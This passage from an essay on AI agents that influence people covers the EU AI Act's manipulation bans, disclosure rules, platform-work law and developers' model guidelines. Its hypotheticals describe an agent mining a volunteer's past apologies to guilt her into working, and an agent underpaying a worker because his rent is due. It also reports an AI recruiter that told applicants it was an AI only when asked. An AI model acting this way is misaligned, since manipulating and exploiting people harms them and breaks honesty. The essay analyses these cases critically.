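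The first is the *technique*, which must be subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative". The last term covers techniques that aim to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, often by exploiting a bias or a psychological weakness. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation, since a system can learn it from training data or human feedback. If the manipulation is incidental, a provider that took suitable precautions can avoid the ban. This is close to the view that manipulation can be careless, but here the provider's carelessness matters as well as the agent's.

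The guilt message probably meets this element. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages, and the agent chose guilt because of Dana's old apologies. The message can qualify even though Dana sees that it plays on her guilt, because the Act doesn't treat secrecy as essential to manipulation. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist.

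The second element is *material distortion of behaviour*. The technique must substantially reduce someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. According to the Commission, an informed person also knows how the system may affect their behaviour. Dana doesn't know this, but she does know the agent's goal and can think about it for days.

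Regulators would normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react. For personalised manipulation, the Commission lets them consider the particular person instead, so they could take into account how easily Dana feels guilty. They would need to show only that the message could distort her decision, not that it did. It is unclear whether the message would meet this part of the test.

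The case does not meet the third element, *significant harm*, which can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the person is. A lost Saturday and an uneasy evening fall well short of significant harm. It would be different if Dana had a heart condition and the agent kept pressing her to drag shopping trolleys out of the mud. In one of the Commission's examples, a wellbeing chatbot encourages excessive exercise that could give a user a heart attack.

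The trust could therefore send the guilt message without breaking this ban. None of the philosophical accounts of manipulation requires such serious harm, but the requirement is easier to defend in a law that carries very large fines. The European Commission accepts that some manipulative systems remain outside the ban, and gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm because the smokers' health improves, but someone who cares about endorsement would still want to know whether they had agreed to the method.

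The threshold also makes it hard to deal with small harms to many people. The Commission considers how many people are affected, but requires the effect on each individual to be significant. Suppose an agent sends messages designed to make people feel guilty to 100,000 users, and each gives up two hours they would rather have spent elsewhere. Together they lose 200,000 hours, about a hundred years of full-time work, but no individual has suffered significant harm.

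Other EU laws have lower thresholds. Consumer law bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm, but Dana isn't buying anything. Data protection law may help her more, because it requires the trust to use her personal data fairly and transparently. She agreed to hear about clean-ups, and the trust would find it hard to argue that this covered searching through her apologies to find a weakness.

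We don't yet know how strictly regulators will apply the ban. It took effect in February 2025, and a year later the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement action. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) notes that the rules on enforcement would apply only from August 2026. In that review, the Commission decided to monitor AI companions, addictive design and "dark patterns" (interfaces that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make). It thinks the existing bans cover the worst cases. The two bans the EU has since added to Article 5 cover intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not manipulation, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

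### Exploiting Joel's need for money

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but regulators don't have to show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. That makes it more useful to Joel, who may understand an offer but be unable to refuse it.

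Dana's tendency to feel guilty doesn't count as a vulnerability of this kind. The European Commission excludes loneliness and grievances because anyone can experience them, although exploiting them may fall under the first ban. Joel has a better case, since the Commission says temporary unemployment may count.

Suppose the agent notices that Joel answers fastest when his rent is due, and offers him $14 an hour while the other paid workers get $20. If he works 30 hours a week, he earns $180 a week less than he would at their rate, or $4,680 less over six months. For someone who can barely pay the rent, that could be significant financial harm. The Commission gives a similar example, in which insurers exploit poorer customers' situation by charging them more for the same cover.

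Joel's lawyer would still have to show that the agent exploited his situation and distorted his behaviour. The trust could reply that its offer was honest and that Joel took it because it was better than no work. Under the Act, someone's circumstances can make influence wrongful even when that person understands it, which seems partly in line with the critics of the consent view. But the Act protects Joel only from serious harm, not from the agent's power to set his pay at will.

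### Lawful persuasion

The Commission distinguishes banned manipulation from what it calls *lawful persuasion*. A persuasive system may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it should be open about its aims, give accurate information and leave people free to decide. The agent could therefore show Dana a photograph of a bird tangled in fishing line, provided the photograph was real and the agent was open about why it sent it.

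The European Commission also expects persuasion to align the interests of both sides, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This is a less convincing test, because a seller can honestly persuade someone to buy a bicycle while caring only about the sale, and a friend can manipulate someone while sincerely wanting to help.

Consent can also make an unusual technique acceptable. The Commission says that a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if users know about the techniques and freely agree to them. This answer draws on both the consent view and the endorsement view, because the user accepts the method as well as the goal. It also suggests that the trust with the leaderboard should explain the streak and let people choose whether to have one.

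### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has also required providers to design AI systems that talk directly to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the rule covers AI agents, and that people must be told at the start of the first interaction unless it is obvious they are dealing with AI. Providers who break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

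According to *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, a vague notice such as "I am a digital assistant" doesn't meet the requirement to tell people they are dealing with an AI, and neither does a sentence buried in the terms of use. An AI recruiter in the EU therefore couldn't wait for applicants to ask whether it was an AI, as the one at Andon Market in San Francisco did.

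Agents often contact people who never chose to use them. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* explains that the draft guidelines require an agent to identify itself to these people as well as to whoever gave it the task. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* says the final guidelines also require an autonomous agent to disclose on whose behalf it is acting. This helps people who take errands from a stranger's agent, because it tells them where to complain.

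But Dana would learn only that an AI agent was writing to her for the river trust. That is one fact she needs in order to consent. Article 50 doesn't require the agent to tell her that it expected guilt to persuade her, or that the trust hopes to replace its coordinator, and these are the facts most likely to change her mind.

### Rights against an automated manager

The EU has gone further for people who work through digital platforms. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, regulates the software that monitors them and makes decisions about them. The table shows what the directive's main rules would mean for Joel if he found his shifts through such a platform.

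| Subject | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Personal data | Not process data about Joel's emotional or psychological state or his private conversations, and not collect data while he is off duty |
| Information | Tell him in writing which systems monitor him or make decisions about him, and what they take into account |
| Explanation | Explain decisions that software makes or supports, with written reasons if it suspends his account or refuses to pay him |
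| Human decisions | Have a person decide whether to suspend or close his account |
| Review | Answer his request for a review within two weeks, and correct a decision that infringes his rights |
| Pressure | Not use these systems to put undue pressure on him, if he counts as an employee |

The first rule would probably stop a platform from searching Joel's messages for signs of guilt, whether or not he suffered significant harm. So the clearest legal protection against a guilt message is in a labour law, which doesn't cover Dana because she is an unpaid volunteer.

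The rules on explanation and review reflect the republican concern with power. Under them, Joel could find out why he received a low rating and challenge its consequences, which matters more to him than a polite message. The directive also requires platforms to give the people who oversee the software enough training and authority to overrule it, and protects them from dismissal for doing so. Without these requirements, they might simply approve whatever the software decides.

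Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* also notes the directive's presumption of employment. If the facts suggest that a platform controls and directs someone's work, the platform has to prove that the person is not an employee. The presumption matters for the last row of the table because the ban on undue pressure covers only people with an employment relationship.

EU states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany was badly placed to meet that deadline: Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that the government had published no draft by 28 September, three days after the upper house asked for a bill. Hungary had taken no steps towards a law when CMS wrote *From gig to guarantee*. These delays matter because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own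 country has passed a law.

The directive may not cover the river trust, even if the trust pays Joel. It applies to companies that organise people's work at a customer's request, such as food delivery apps. The trust organises work for itself, as does a shop with an AI manager. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workplaces, but the request doesn't create any rights by itself.

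The AI Act will fill part of this gap. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they recruit, assign or evaluate workers, so employers must tell workers about these systems and arrange human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

In the United States, workers' protection depends heavily on which state they work in. The 2025 version of California's "No Robo Bosses" Act would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used in employment decisions and barred employers from relying only on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements covered even harmless tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and discipline,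 and has banned uses that discriminate. That ban does not address an AI manager that treats all workers equally but puts them all under too much pressure.

### When an AI agent does the hiring

No legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so it can't be anyone's employer. According to JURIST, the worker's contract could instead be with the agent's developer, the company that owns the account, or the platform. Andon Labs legally employs the staff at Andon Market, but a worker on RentAHuman may not know which of the three to bring a claim against.

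Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can form a contract for the person who uses it even if no human reviewed the deal. A company can't escape a contract just by saying that its software made it. The harder problem is enforcement. A worker owed $25 has to identify the agent's user, who may be in another country, and a lawsuit would cost far more than the debt.

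It is also uncertain whether the worker is an employee. JURIST notes that courts still disagree about Uber drivers. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that they were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their work closely. In January 2026 an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers. An agent that specifies every step of a task and demands photographs as proof strengthens the case that the worker is an employee, but a ten-minute errand for a stranger looks much less like a job than months of driving for one company.

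Criminal law raises a further difficulty because guilt usually depends on what someone intended or knew. If a person gives an agent a broad, lawful goal and the agent comes up with an unlawful errand, the person may not have intended it, and the worker may not know what the errand is for. The JURIST article borrows a sensible principle from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who wrote in 1986 about a company that gradually replaces all its people with machines. We should judge such an arrangement by who actually controls it, not by its paperwork. In the river clean-up, the trust has that control.

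### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

AI developers can limit influence that no law covers, because they train the models that agents run on. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly describes how the company's models should behave, prohibits a model from using manipulation or hiding relevant facts to steer users toward its own agenda. A model should also support users' ties to other people and not encourage users to become isolated or emotionally reliant on it. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within limits that OpenAI sets.

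These two values can conflict when an agent acts for one person and influences another. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should generally follow instructions, even when some people disagree with the result, because the company values human autonomy. That protects the autonomy of the people who give the instructions, but human agency is a useful value here only if it also includes Dana's. If the trust asks an agent to fill fifteen places every Saturday, the agent can faithfully serve the trust's intent while pressing Dana, who has given it no instructions.

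Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more specific about how Claude may influence people. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency, and it may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This resembles Noggle's trickery account, because Claude may appeal to guilt only if the guilt suits the situation. If Dana had forgotten a promise to help Ruth, Claude could remind her, but it could not make her feel guilty for spending a free Saturday at home.

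The constitution adds that Claude should suspect it is manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable telling them how it is influencing them, or if it expects they would be upset to find out. The guilt message fails this test, because most people would probably be upset to learn that an agent had searched their apologies for a weakness. Unlike the AI Act, the test doesn't depend on significant harm, so it rules out much more.

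Similarly, Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but if they have said they want to learn, or the reliance is clearly bad for them, Claude should take that into account. This is close to the endorsement view, and it would treat a weekly reminder Dana has asked for differently from a rota she is supposed to be learning to write.

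Written rules don't guarantee behaviour. The AI recruiter at Andon Market, which ran on a Claude model, told applicants who asked that it was an AI. This satisfies the constitution's rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. But by Anthropic's test, the recruiter's reason for not telling the other applicants should have been a warning. Training can also work against the rules, since users tend to give high ratings to some conversations that put their autonomy at risk.

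### Open pressure and influence that people ask for

Most of these rules work best against hidden or deceptive influence. Suppose the agent tells Joel plainly that anyone who refuses a Sunday shift will go to the bottom of the list. He knows who is asking and what will happen if he refuses, so Article 50 gives him nothing more. The bans in Article 5 are unlikely to help unless he suffers serious harm. Whether he can object depends mainly on his contract and on ordinary employment law, which protects him least if he is a casual worker.

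People also ask for influence they would otherwise resist. Diana, who wants a trainer to push her to exercise, could agree in advance to nudges and even some guilt. The Commission's language-learning example suggests this is lawful, and Anthropic's test of endorsement on reflection would probably allow it too. But neither settles how long her agreement lasts. For example, she may have agreed to a reminder before work, but six months later the agent may have learned that she exercises most when it mentions her father's heart attack.

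A developer could ask users to consent to particular tactics rather than to a goal. The trainer would have to ask Diana before it used her family's medical history, and she could withdraw her permission without losing the reminders. It should ask her when she is calm, not while she is on the couch feeling guilty.
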